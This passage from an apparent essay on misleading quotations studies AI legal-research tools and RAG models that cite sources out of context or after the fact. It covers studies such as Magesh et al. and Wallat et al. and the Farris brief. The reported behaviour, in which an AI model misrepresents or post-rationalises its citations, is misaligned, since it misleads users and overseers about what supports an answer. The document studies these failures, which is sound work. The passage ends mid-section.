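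*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of misleading citations by AI tools for legal research. One tool, Ask Practical Law AI, was asked whether people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. It answered yes and cited an article that describes a federal ban on possessing guns. After a "However", the same article reports that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, so the answer soon had better legal support, but the cited article didn't support it.

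Authors also report statements that they don't endorse. Westlaw's research tool credited a court with recognising that players of the online game *Second Life* fully owned the intellectual property in what they created. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. The opinion does contain the phrase "participants' full intellectual property protection", in a sentence that names the company. Judges can also spend pages setting out one side's argument before they reject it, and a sentence from those pages may not show whose argument it is.

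The same confusion arises with characters and dissenting judges. Shakespeare wrote "The first thing we do, let's kill all the lawyers" for a rebel's henchman to say. A play names the speaker right before the line, but a reader may need most of a novel to learn that its narrator is lying. Chief Justice Roberts ended his dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case on same-sex marriage, by telling readers not to celebrate the Constitution, because "It had nothing to do with it." A model could quote this as the Supreme Court's view, although the majority held the opposite. A checker that read one more sentence would find "I respectfully dissent" and catch the mistake. If the quotation came from the middle of a long dissent, the nearest such signal might be many pages away.

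An ellipsis can join words that the author kept apart. A 2007 advertisement for *Live Free or Die Hard* quoted the *New York Daily News* as calling the film "hysterically... entertaining", when the newspaper had called it "hysterically overproduced and surprisingly entertaining". A checker has to read everything the ellipsis replaces, which here is three words but could be a hundred pages. More crudely, the promoters of the television series *Lost* shortened "the most confusing, asinine, ridiculous—yet somehow addictively awesome—television show of all time" to "the most addictively awesome television show of all time", without an ellipsis. An ordinary quotation check would catch the *Lost* advertisement, but a check that accepts ellipses could miss the problem with the film advertisement.

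Finally, a later part of a document can reverse an earlier one. In *Byrd v. State*, the Missouri Supreme Court described a law that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and then struck the law down. Lexis+ AI, another of the tools, cited *Byrd* for the ban without mentioning that ruling. It also presented an old California rule on searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. Because a court can reject a rule anywhere in its opinion, a checker has to read to the end.

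A program that reads 200 words on either side of a quotation would therefore catch the film advertisements but could miss a definition on page one or a reversal on page forty. With a limit of 2,000 words, it could still miss such passages in longer documents. A better procedure follows the document's structure by finding the heading and the speaker, looking up defined terms, and searching the rest of the text for later mentions of the same point. If the document is short enough, it is simpler to read all of it.

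### Whether the full quotation corrects the reader

The journalist Milton Mayer coined the word "contextomy" to describe how Julius Streicher, the editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, printed shortened passages from the Talmud so that they seemed to recommend greed and ritual murder. Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, used the term in two 2005 articles for selective excerpts that distort what the source meant. His work indicates that the distortion can continue to affect people after they have read the quotation in its original context.

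That result fits other research, which finds that corrections generally reduce the influence of misinformation without eliminating it. The evidence is less consistent for impressions of people, which matter when the misleading quotation is an alleged confession or insult. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues describe a study in which four experiments found no lingering effect on such impressions after a retraction, but suspect that the way it measured them may have hidden one.

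If McGlone's result carries over to AI answers, a link to the source is a weak remedy for a misleading quotation. The reader has to open the link, find the passage and notice the problem, and even then may keep some of the first impression. It would be better to catch the quotation before anyone reads it.

### True findings and unstated steps

Health misinformation often starts from a real study. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, analysed false claims that cite a scientific publication as proof. They represent each claim as an argument. The publication supplies an accurate premise $p_0$, but $p_0$ doesn't establish the false claim $\bar c$ without a set $\bar P$ of false premises, which the person making the claim leaves unstated:

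$$\{p_0\}\not\Rightarrow \bar c, \qquad \{p_0\}\cup\bar P\Rightarrow \bar c.$$

Here the arrow means strong support, which is weaker than logical proof. For example, one claim is that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair. The accurate premise is that the virus's spike protein inhibits it, and the unstated premise is that the vaccine's spike protein behaves the same way. A reader who sees only "spike protein", without the study's description of which protein it examined, won't notice this assumption.

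Another claim, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, is based on a study in which chloroquine reduced infection by "the coronavirus". The experiments used cell cultures, not people, and the virus was SARS-CoV-1, a relative of the one that causes COVID-19. The study's finding can be quoted exactly and still mislead, because "infection" and "coronavirus" have narrower meanings in the study than in the claim.

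The dataset draws on 527 articles from Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. Annotators identified 208 links to misrepresented publications in these articles and could reconstruct 184 arguments, which contained 435 gaps, an average of 2.4 each. Restoring one missing fact therefore often leaves other gaps in the argument. Even with the fact-checkers' explanations, each annotator found on average only 72.5% of the gaps in the 70 arguments that all three annotated in full.

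Glockner and colleagues then gave two language models the false claim, the accurate premise and the piece of context that exposed each gap in the reasoning. The models had to write the missing premise and choose its type from nine kinds of fallacy. GPT-4's first choice matched the annotators for 32% of gaps, compared with 22% for Llama 2 and 13% for random guessing. GPT-4 got at least one gap right in 57% of arguments. When the researchers also supplied the missing premise, GPT-4 named the fallacy correctly up to 77% of the time, so most of its difficulty was in writing that premise.

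Its own premises were better than these figures suggest. In a manual review of one version of the prompt, an estimated 87% of them plausibly filled the gap, even though the fallacy label was often wrong. Both models are now several generations old, and *MisSynth* (2025) uses synthetic training data to improve performance on the same task. More importantly for quotation checking, the models were given the relevant context and the fact that every claim was false, whereas a checker has to find the context and work out whether the claim is false. The annotators also paraphrased the studies from fact-checking articles and included no true claims, so *Missci* shows how an accurate finding can mislead but not how often it does.

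### Real cases, wrong holdings

Law is a demanding test for citations because much of a court's opinion isn't the court's decision. Magesh and colleagues preregistered 202 legal questions, 40 of them copied word for word from existing question sets. They put the questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases and to GPT-4 without a database, then graded the answers by hand.

An answer is *misgrounded* if it is correct but the sources cited for its key points don't apply or are misinterpreted. For example, an answer might correctly state that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning that doesn't support the statement.

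In the study, an answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the study's figure for GPT-4 as 43%. Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low partly because it gave no answer, or an answer without proper citations, on 62% of the questions. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for at least one error.

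These rates don't measure how often the tools took a source out of context. They combine false statements with bad citations, and an answer that misread a ruling and therefore got the law wrong counts as incorrect, not misgrounded. "Misgrounded" also covers citations to cases from the wrong jurisdiction, which the tool may have read correctly. The closest evidence is a breakdown of causes, in which one answer could have several. Among Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 61% involved a reasoning error, often after the tool had found useful documents. Among Lexis+ AI's, 28% involved a reasoning error and 47% involved poor searching. Even with the right text, a model may misidentify who is speaking.

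Even reading the whole cited document may not be enough, because the missing context can be in another court's later decision. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's own system for flagging outdated cases gave it a positive symbol.

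The study is also dated. The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool before the study came out. For this reason, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current products. It also points to a newer federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit dealt with briefs drafted in CoCounsel, a Westlaw product that the lawyer's office had acquired in August 2025.

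The defendant, John Farris, was appealing because his recommended sentence had been lengthened for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had an assistant upload documents to CoCounsel, worked on the resulting draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". A quotation check would have caught the three quotations they found, which were attributed to genuine authorities but appeared in none of them.

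It wouldn't have caught how the brief misdescribed the cases themselves. The brief cited *United States v. Washington* as a case in which the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar increase, but the court had upheld it. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case in which nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone. The court did set aside the increase in *Anthony*, but on a narrow question about counting, and the defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

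The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities did not excuse Farris's lawyer. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris was not at fault but had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Companies have encouraged some of this confidence. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues consider this claim defensible only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, they point out, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and never hallucinate. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, one party in an American case cited the company's assurance to justify relying on the tool, and the attorney was later fined $3,500. LexisNexis now advertises fewer hallucinations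 instead of none.

### Every quotation leaves something out

Every quotation omits context, since one that omitted nothing would be a copy of the whole document. Complaining that a quotation is out of context can also be a way to evade it. Logically Fallacious, a website about errors in reasoning, suggests asking anyone who makes this complaint to explain the words in context, because some people can't. A checker therefore needs a way to tell a misleading omission from an ordinary one.

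A workable test is whether the omitted text would change a competent reader's judgement of the claim. It can be applied in four steps.

1. Write down the exact claim that the quotation accompanies.
2. Judge how well the quotation alone supports it.
3. Read the rest of the document, or at least the parts that identify the speaker, define the terms and return to the same point, and judge the claim again.
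4. If the claim now looks false or clearly less certain, the omission is misleading.

Suppose a politician says in an interview that he was a thief, and adds that he stole a lollipop when he was three. Quoting only the first part as evidence that he is dishonest is misleading because it leaves out his age and what he stole. The quotation can omit details that don't affect the claim, such as the lollipop's flavour.

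Whether a quotation misleads depends partly on the claim it is used to support. The description of the camping law in *Byrd* is good evidence that Missouri's legislature passed such a law, even if quoted without the court's decision. The same words are misleading as evidence that camping on state land is a crime today. A program therefore can't label a passage "safe to quote" in advance.

The reader has to be competent because the decisive text is sometimes easy to misread. A layperson could read every page of an opinion and not realise that one paragraph describes a lower court's ruling. Competent readers still sometimes disagree. In the legal study, a second grader agreed with the original grade on 85% of 48 sampled answers (kappa 0.77). The *Missci* annotators agreed less about which fallacy an argument contained (0.52 on a similar scale). The tasks are too different for a strict comparison,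 but the results suggest that readers agree more easily on whether a citation is faulty than on why. The test requires only the first judgement. It also catches contrary evidence elsewhere in the same document, but not in a different one.

Even careful writing can easily mislead in this way, as a citation of the legal study's results shows. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions in passing that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, "according to a 2025 article". The figures and publication year are accurate, but the tests took place in spring 2024. Knowing the test date would change how a competent reader judges a claim about how often these systems hallucinate now. It would matter much less to the claim that they still hallucinate at all, for which the library also cites *Farris*.

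## Accurate quotations with the counter-evidence left out

Suppose ten schools tried a reading programme, and a report on it has one sentence about the results at each school. Scores rose at two of them, Ashfield and Brookside, and at none of the others. Someone who claims that the programme works quotes "Reading scores rose at Ashfield" and "Reading scores rose at Brookside". Both quotations are accurate and keep their original meaning, and each is some evidence for the claim. But quoting only these two is cherry-picking, which misrepresents the report by leaving out the eight schools where scores didn't rise.

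A second report could contain the same two sentences, but with scores rising at all ten schools. The two quotations would then be a fair sample. A test that examines only a quotation, the text that determines its meaning and the claim gets the same inputs for both reports, so it has to give the same verdict. It either passes the cherry-picked quotations or rejects the fair ones. Testing every quotation doesn't help, because the two reports differ only in sentences that nobody quoted.

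A checker using the four-step test for misleading omissions would catch the first report, but only by weighing the claim against the eight unquoted sentences, and the quotations hardly matter to that comparison.

### What two quotations are worth

Suppose scores rise at each school with probability 0.8 if the programme works and 0.3 if it doesn't, independently of the other schools. A judge who can't read the report first gives the claim a probability of one half, then sees two favourable sentences.

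If the judge takes the two sentences for a random sample, the calculation is short. The chance that two randomly chosen sentences are both favourable is $0.8^2=0.64$ if the programme works and $0.3^2=0.09$ if it doesn't. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{two favourable at random})=\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.09}\approx 0.88.$$

But suppose an advocate for the programme searches all ten sentences and shows two favourable ones whenever there are at least two. (Some AI experiments deliberately set this up by assigning a lone "consultant" an answer that may be wrong, and the consultant can hide contrary quotations.) The judge then learns only that at least two of the ten sentences are favourable. Let $X$ be the number of favourable sentences.

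1. If the programme works, the advocate finds fewer than two with probability $0.2^{10}+10(0.8)(0.2)^9\approx 0.000004$, and so succeeds with probability 0.999996.
2. If it doesn't work, the advocate finds fewer than two with probability $0.7^{10}+10(0.3)(0.7)^9\approx 0.028+0.121=0.149$, and so succeeds with probability 0.851.
3. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{works}\mid X\ge 2)=\frac{0.999996}{0.999996+0.851}\approx 0.54.$$

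The judge should give the quotations very little weight, because the advocate could have produced two like them 85% of the time even if the programme were useless. This kind of evidence is weaker when the source is longer. With twenty schools instead of ten, the advocate would succeed more than 99% of the time, and the correct figure would drop to 0.502.

Demanding more quotations helps the judge. The table gives the probability that the programme works when the judge has seen a required number of favourable sentences from the ten, assuming the advocate shows that many whenever they exist.

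| Favourable quotations shown | If drawn at random | If the advocate searched for them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.877 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

Six favourable quotations from a report with ten relevant sentences are strong evidence, even from an advocate, because a useless programme would yield that many less than 5% of the time. The judge needs to know the total to work this out, since six favourable sentences out of sixty would be a poor result.

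### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose next that the advocate may quote as many sentences as it likes, and the judge knows there are ten sentences. If the advocate still shows only two, the judge should infer that scores rose at exactly two schools. That result has a probability of about 0.00007 if the programme works and 0.233 if it doesn't, so the claim's probability falls to about 0.03%. The same two quotations can therefore justify a probability of 88%, 54% or 0.03%, depending on how someone chose them and what else that person could have shown.

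An advocate whose ten sentences were all favourable would show all ten, so a judge who sees only nine can conclude that the tenth is unfavourable. An advocate with nine favourable sentences gains nothing by showing eight, because the judge would count the other two as unfavourable. The same reasoning applies at each number down to zero. Economists call this *unravelling*. If the judge assumes the worst about anything withheld, the advocate's best response is to withhold nothing important.

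Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. A salesman whose commission rises with the quantity he sells has $N$ pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. For quoted text, a quotation check prevents misreporting. In every equilibrium in which the buyer takes each report into account and acts on it sensibly, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom notes that the argument is essentially Sanford Grossman's, published the same year in an article on warranties.

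The proof is brief. Let $\theta$ be the product's quality, $x$ the salesman's data and $r(x)$ the report he chooses to make. He always has the option of disclosing everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would:

$$E[\theta\mid x]\;\le\;E[\theta\mid r(x)]\quad\text{for every }x.$$

But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so both sides have the same average, $E[\theta]$. Since the right-hand side is never lower than the left, the two must be equal in every case that actually arises, and the salesman gains nothing by concealment.

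This assumes that the salesman can't lie and can disclose as much as he wants at no cost, and that the buyer knows where the salesman's interests lie and draws the sceptical conclusion. It also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom points out that this last premise is strong, since it amounts to assuming that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

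That premise fails when a judge can't read the source. A quotation check confirms the passages the advocate shows, but the judge doesn't know how many other relevant passages exist. If the advocate stops after two quotations, it may be hiding eight failures, or the source may have nothing more on the subject. Milgrom suggested treating $N$ as a random number that the buyer can't verify, but didn't explore that case.

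A small calculation shows what can happen. Suppose the report covers either two schools or ten, with equal probability, and only the advocate knows which. An advocate whose ten-school report contains five rises won't quote all five. That would reveal the longer report, and five rises in ten would give the claim a probability of only 0.20. It is better off quoting two and passing for someone with a two-school report. An advocate with six rises in ten does better to quote them all, which gives 0.71. So two quotations could come from a short report in which both schools improved, or from a long one with between two and five rises:

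$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{two shown})=\frac{0.64+0.033}{(0.64+0.033)+(0.09+0.803)}\approx 0.43.$$

In each bracket, the first number is the probability of two rises in a two-school report and the second is the probability of two to five rises in a ten-school report. At 0.43, the advocate with five rises still prefers to hide three and the advocate with six still prefers to show them all, so neither has a reason to change. An honest advocate with two schools and two rises deserves 0.88 but also gets 0.43, because the judge can't distinguish it from the others.

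A limit on length also stops the unravelling, even if the judge knows how much evidence exists. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only $k$ of the $N$ pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The advocate behind the figure of 0.54 does the same, and its silence about the other eight schools isn't damning because the two-quotation limit explains it. An advocate has the same excuse in any system that asks for a brief answer with one or two quotations.

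### Whether an opponent would fill the gap

Courts deal with selective evidence by letting the other side present evidence too. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information, again assuming that the parties' evidence is verifiable. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences, because unravelling already brings the information out. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for much of what the decision-maker lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

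A second advocate gives a judge little protection if both advocates want the same passages hidden. Two companies that both sell the reading programme, for instance, compete for the same customers, but neither would gain by quoting the eight failures, whereas a publisher of a different programme would. Two copies of one language model with similar blind spots might also overlook the same passages, even with no incentive to hide them.

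A length limit weakens even fully opposed advocates. Suppose each side in the ten-school example can show the judge at most two sentences, and the judge picks the more probable answer. The table compares how often the judge would be right under different arrangements.

| What the judge sees | Judge is right |
|---|---|
| Up to two favourable sentences, chosen by the programme's advocate | 57.5% |
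| Up to two favourable and two contrary sentences, chosen by opposing advocates | 68.8% |
| Two sentences drawn at random | 77.5% |
| All ten sentences | 96.0% |

The opponent helps, but the judge learns more from two sentences drawn at random than from up to four chosen by the rivals. The judge sees two sentences on each side whether scores rose at two schools or at eight. The opponent is mainly useful when scores rose at nine or ten schools, because the judge can then see that it couldn't find two contrary sentences.

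The table probably understates what an opponent can do, because it treats all sentences as equally informative. Real sources often contain a decisive sentence, such as a report's conclusion that the programme failed, and an opponent who can read the source would quote that first.

### Selective citation in research on a muscle disease

Scientists also cite selectively, even when nobody has assigned them a side to argue. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that in sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. This protein also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented the belief as likely or established fact.

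Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements on the subject and found 242 that addressed these molecules. He classified the 675 citations behind those statements as supportive, neutral or critical. Only ten of the papers contained experimental data directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of the four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, reported on 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven had five or fewer each, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres.

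These ten papers received 214 citations from other papers. The four supportive papers received 94% of them, about 50 each, and the six critical papers received 6%, about two each. The imbalance was even greater where researchers needed to justify an experiment. Seventeen papers presented animals or cell cultures as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to the original data went to the four supportive papers.

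Two of the neglected papers came from the same group as the four famous ones, so prejudice against rival laboratories doesn't explain the neglect well. One of the two reported that immune cells invading the muscle produce β amyloid, and that they also do so in other inflammatory muscle diseases. Its authors never cited these data again, though they cited other papers with original data on the subject 104 times.

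The pattern also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 from the US National Institutes of Health, which released nine. Of the 23 citations to the original data in those nine, 20 were to supportive papers and one was to critical content. The other two cited a critical paper as though it supported the claim, which is closer to quoting out of context than to cherry-picking.

About two-thirds of the 675 citations led to reviews and other papers with no original data on the claim. A reader who followed a citation to one of the four supportive papers would have found real data in the claim's favour. To notice the problem, the reader would have needed the other six papers, and no review article mentioned the data against the claim. Some people who wrote one-sided papers may not have known that this data existed. An honest author who relies on the reviews will repeat their omissions,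 and a language model that retrieves those reviews may do the same.

Greenberg also ran a simulation in which every supportive statement acknowledged comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities", by a measure like those search engines use to rank web pages. The added citations partly guarantee this result, but it suggests that selective citation helped keep the critical findings obscure. Greenberg didn't test whether the belief was true. The study covers one belief in one specialty, and its classifications depend on how he read the papers. A second investigator checked 17% of the statements and citations he extracted.

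Similar evidence comes from lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer has spread. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation analysis of 51 follow-up studies, in which a paper questioning whether the operation works was cited only twice. The review isn't neutral, since it calls the citing authors "the believers".

Counting citations can also mislead, because older papers have had more chances to be cited. Measuring what people left out requires knowing what they could have included, so *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* divides the citations each paper received by the number it could have received. One 2011 paper on swimming pools ranked sixth by raw count, with 11 citations. But only 12 later papers could have cited it, so its rate was 92%, compared with 76% for the most-cited paper.

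### A label for true but misleading claims

Fact-checkers regularly deal with claims that are accurate but incomplete. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions and answers, with web sources for the answers, and then labelled the claim. Besides the usual "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", they could choose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

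This label is for claims that mislead without being explicitly refuted, including technically true claims that leave out important context and claims on which the sources disagree. The annotators' guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. The record of every election she entered would support that claim. The label can also apply when the situation has changed recently, such as when someone calls Alice a strong supporter of industrial subsidies without mentioning that she used to oppose them. A claim that she has *always* supported them should be labeled "refuted".

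The conflicting label applies to 6.4% of the 3,068 training claims, 7.6% of the 500 development claims and 6.3% of the 1,000 test claims, or about 6.5% of the whole dataset. These figures don't measure the rate of cherry-picking, because the label also includes honest disagreement between sources. Fact-checkers also tend to select claims that look false, which is why 58% of the dataset is labelled "refuted". The share could be very different in ordinary speech or in a chatbot's answers.

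It is also unclear how reliably people apply the conflicting label. When a second set of annotators relabeled 100 claims, kappa across all four labels was 0.619, which is respectable for this kind of work. But Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that nobody has reported agreement for the conflicting label separately. A random sample of 100 claims would include only six or seven with that label, too few for a useful estimate.

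### What a completeness check would require

A program can confirm that a quotation exists by finding it in the source. It is harder to confirm that nothing important was left out, because that requires establishing that the source contains no contrary passage. If a checker finds such a passage, a quotation check can verify its wording at once, but finding none could mean either that the source has none or that the search missed it.

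The search for counter-evidence has to cover the whole source, and the person or program that made the claim shouldn't choose what to search. Xu notes that a verdict can be correct for the retrieved passages even when they omit the other side. In the clinical study, a judge model searched the guideline sections for missing support, and a similar search could look for contrary passages instead. But those sections had been selected in advance, so it would have missed a conflicting recommendation elsewhere in the guidelines.

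The checker also has to know what to search for. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims and found that web searches based on the claim and on model-generated questions returned useful evidence for only nine. Searches using questions written by human annotators would have returned it for 16. A search for "Alice" and "lost an election" may never turn up the fact that she had no opponents, because the words don't overlap, so somebody has to think of asking who ran against her.

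When the evidence is spread across a literature, someone has to judge which papers to include. Greenberg included only English-language papers in one medical index and still had 766 to search for one belief. *Micropublications* proposes that researchers publish their claims and evidence in a common machine-readable format, which would divide the work of building networks of claims and evidence among many people. This would help only with papers whose authors or readers had put the claims and evidence into that format.

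A completeness check then needs a standard of relevance, and the obvious one, counting any evidence against a claim, performs badly. The first automatic system for AVeriTeC labelled a claim as conflicting if it classified any piece of evidence as supporting the claim and any other as refuting it. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of the claims it labelled as conflicting really had that label. It often mistook answers that merely added context for refutations. The system used a small, older model, and Xu found that recent judge models often make the opposite mistake, labelling a claim as supported or refuted when the correct label is "conflicting". A better model would misread fewer passages, but the rule would still be too crude, because almost any substantial document contains something that counts slightly against its main conclusion.

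A more sensible standard is the one for misleading omissions, which is whether the missing text would change a competent reader's judgement. The checker has to apply it to the missing passages together. In the school example, a judge who sees two favourable sentences at random arrives at 0.88. One contrary sentence lowers this to 0.67, which still favours the programme, and a second lowers it to 0.37. A checker that tested each of the eight omitted sentences separately would find that none reversed the verdict. However, combining passages risks double-counting, because several may report the same data, as two of Greenberg's supportive papers probably did.

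Finally, a disclosure rule has to limit how much an answer must disclose. AVeriTeC allows a system at most ten question-and-answer pairs per claim. A cap alone isn't enough, since Milgrom's salesman responds to a cap by showing his best items. The rule also has to govern which evidence is selected, for example by requiring the strongest contrary passage alongside the strongest favourable one, or a sample drawn by someone else.

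A count is often the best way to disclose the counter-evidence. "Scores rose at two of the ten schools" is shorter than the two quotations and, under the example's assumptions, gives the judge as much information about the programme as all ten sentences would. Where the evidence varies in quality, as it did in the literature Greenberg studied, the count should come with a description of the strongest studies on each side. String matching can't verify a count unless the source states it, so someone other than the advocate has to check the report to confirm that there were ten schools and that scores rose at only two.

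## Citations added to an answer the model already had

A citation can pass every test described so far and still lack citation faithfulness. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer from what it learned in training, usually called its *memory*, and then cite an encyclopaedia entry because it names Berlin. The citation is correct, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the answer came from the entry.

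### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define the property that this citation lacks. Let $A$ be the documents that a program has retrieved for the model, $s$ a statement in the answer and $a$ the document that it cites. The citation is *faithful* if

1. $a$ is in $A$,
2. $a$ supports $s$, and
3. $a$ had a causal effect on $s$.

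A *post-rationalised* citation fails the third condition, because the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that fit the answer. It can also fail the second condition. A model that only matches words might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife for the claim that Berlin is Germany's capital.

Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and looking for sources afterwards. It is uncertain whether a model that already has the documents when it answers does the same. Nobody can see the third condition in the output, so Wallat and colleagues propose testing two of its consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, a faithful model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for instance from memory. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citations should not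 change. Passing both tests is necessary for a citation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They ran a compressed 4-bit version on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer.

1. The model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations.
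2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

The model did so 57% of the time when the altered passage was one it had judged relevant but never cited. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random documents (116 of the 936 answers in which the original phrase recurred).

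The abstract's figure of "up to 57%" of citations is the rate for one model in the artificial condition, out of three, most likely to induce post-rationalised citations. It is not the rate for ordinary citations. The test shows that a few stray words can attract a citation, so the position of a citation is poor evidence of which passage the model used. It does not show that the answers came from memory, because the passage that the model first cited was usually still there and the answer may well have come from it.

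### A control, and a lower estimate

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model about a fifteenth the size of Command R+. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

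Their addition is a control. An altered passage might have attracted a citation even without the planted words, so they ran the test again with those words removed and subtracted:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{not planted}).$$

The main version of the test plants words in a retrieved but uncited passage, so the second term is zero by construction. Removing the words restores the original input, and the model, which always picked its most probable next word, repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite the passage. The control matters far more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation to such a passage counts, the raw rate is 79% to 90%, but the rate without the planted words is 100% because the researchers chose passages that the answer cited. Counting only citations attached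 to the claim being tested lowers the raw rate to between 11% and 20%.

On Natural Questions, the main version gave 14.0%, against 57% for Command R+. The control can't explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing on this dataset. Part of the gap arises because Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, including those in which the planted words did not recur. Those words recur in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting, so if planting leaves that share unchanged, excluding the other answers would raise 14% to about 23% at most. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different model, the longer planted phrase or other details of the set-up, but no experiment has separated these factors.

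Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference. The table gives each model's attributable rate, in per cent, on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
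| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was detectably better than the model it started from, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the citations. R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), the only difference too large to put down to chance. A real improvement could still have gone unnoticed. The interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions extends to a 6.9-point fall in the rate, which would halve it.

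The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions, because Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair but leaves open how the agents cite when they search for themselves. The agents' training also differed from the base model's in more than reinforcement learning, since it exposed them to retrieval tasks.

The planting test is also open to doubt. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it might just be following instructions. That explanation fits the Ledger case poorly, since the planted words there don't even name a role, but Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often it would fit.

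### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) examined where the answer comes from, whereas the planting test examines where the citation goes. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded the cases, roughly one in five, where the model did neither.

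When the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, for example, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. But when the passages put the first iPhone in 1967, it gave the absurd answer that Apple released the iPhone on June 29, 1967, with a faithful citation.

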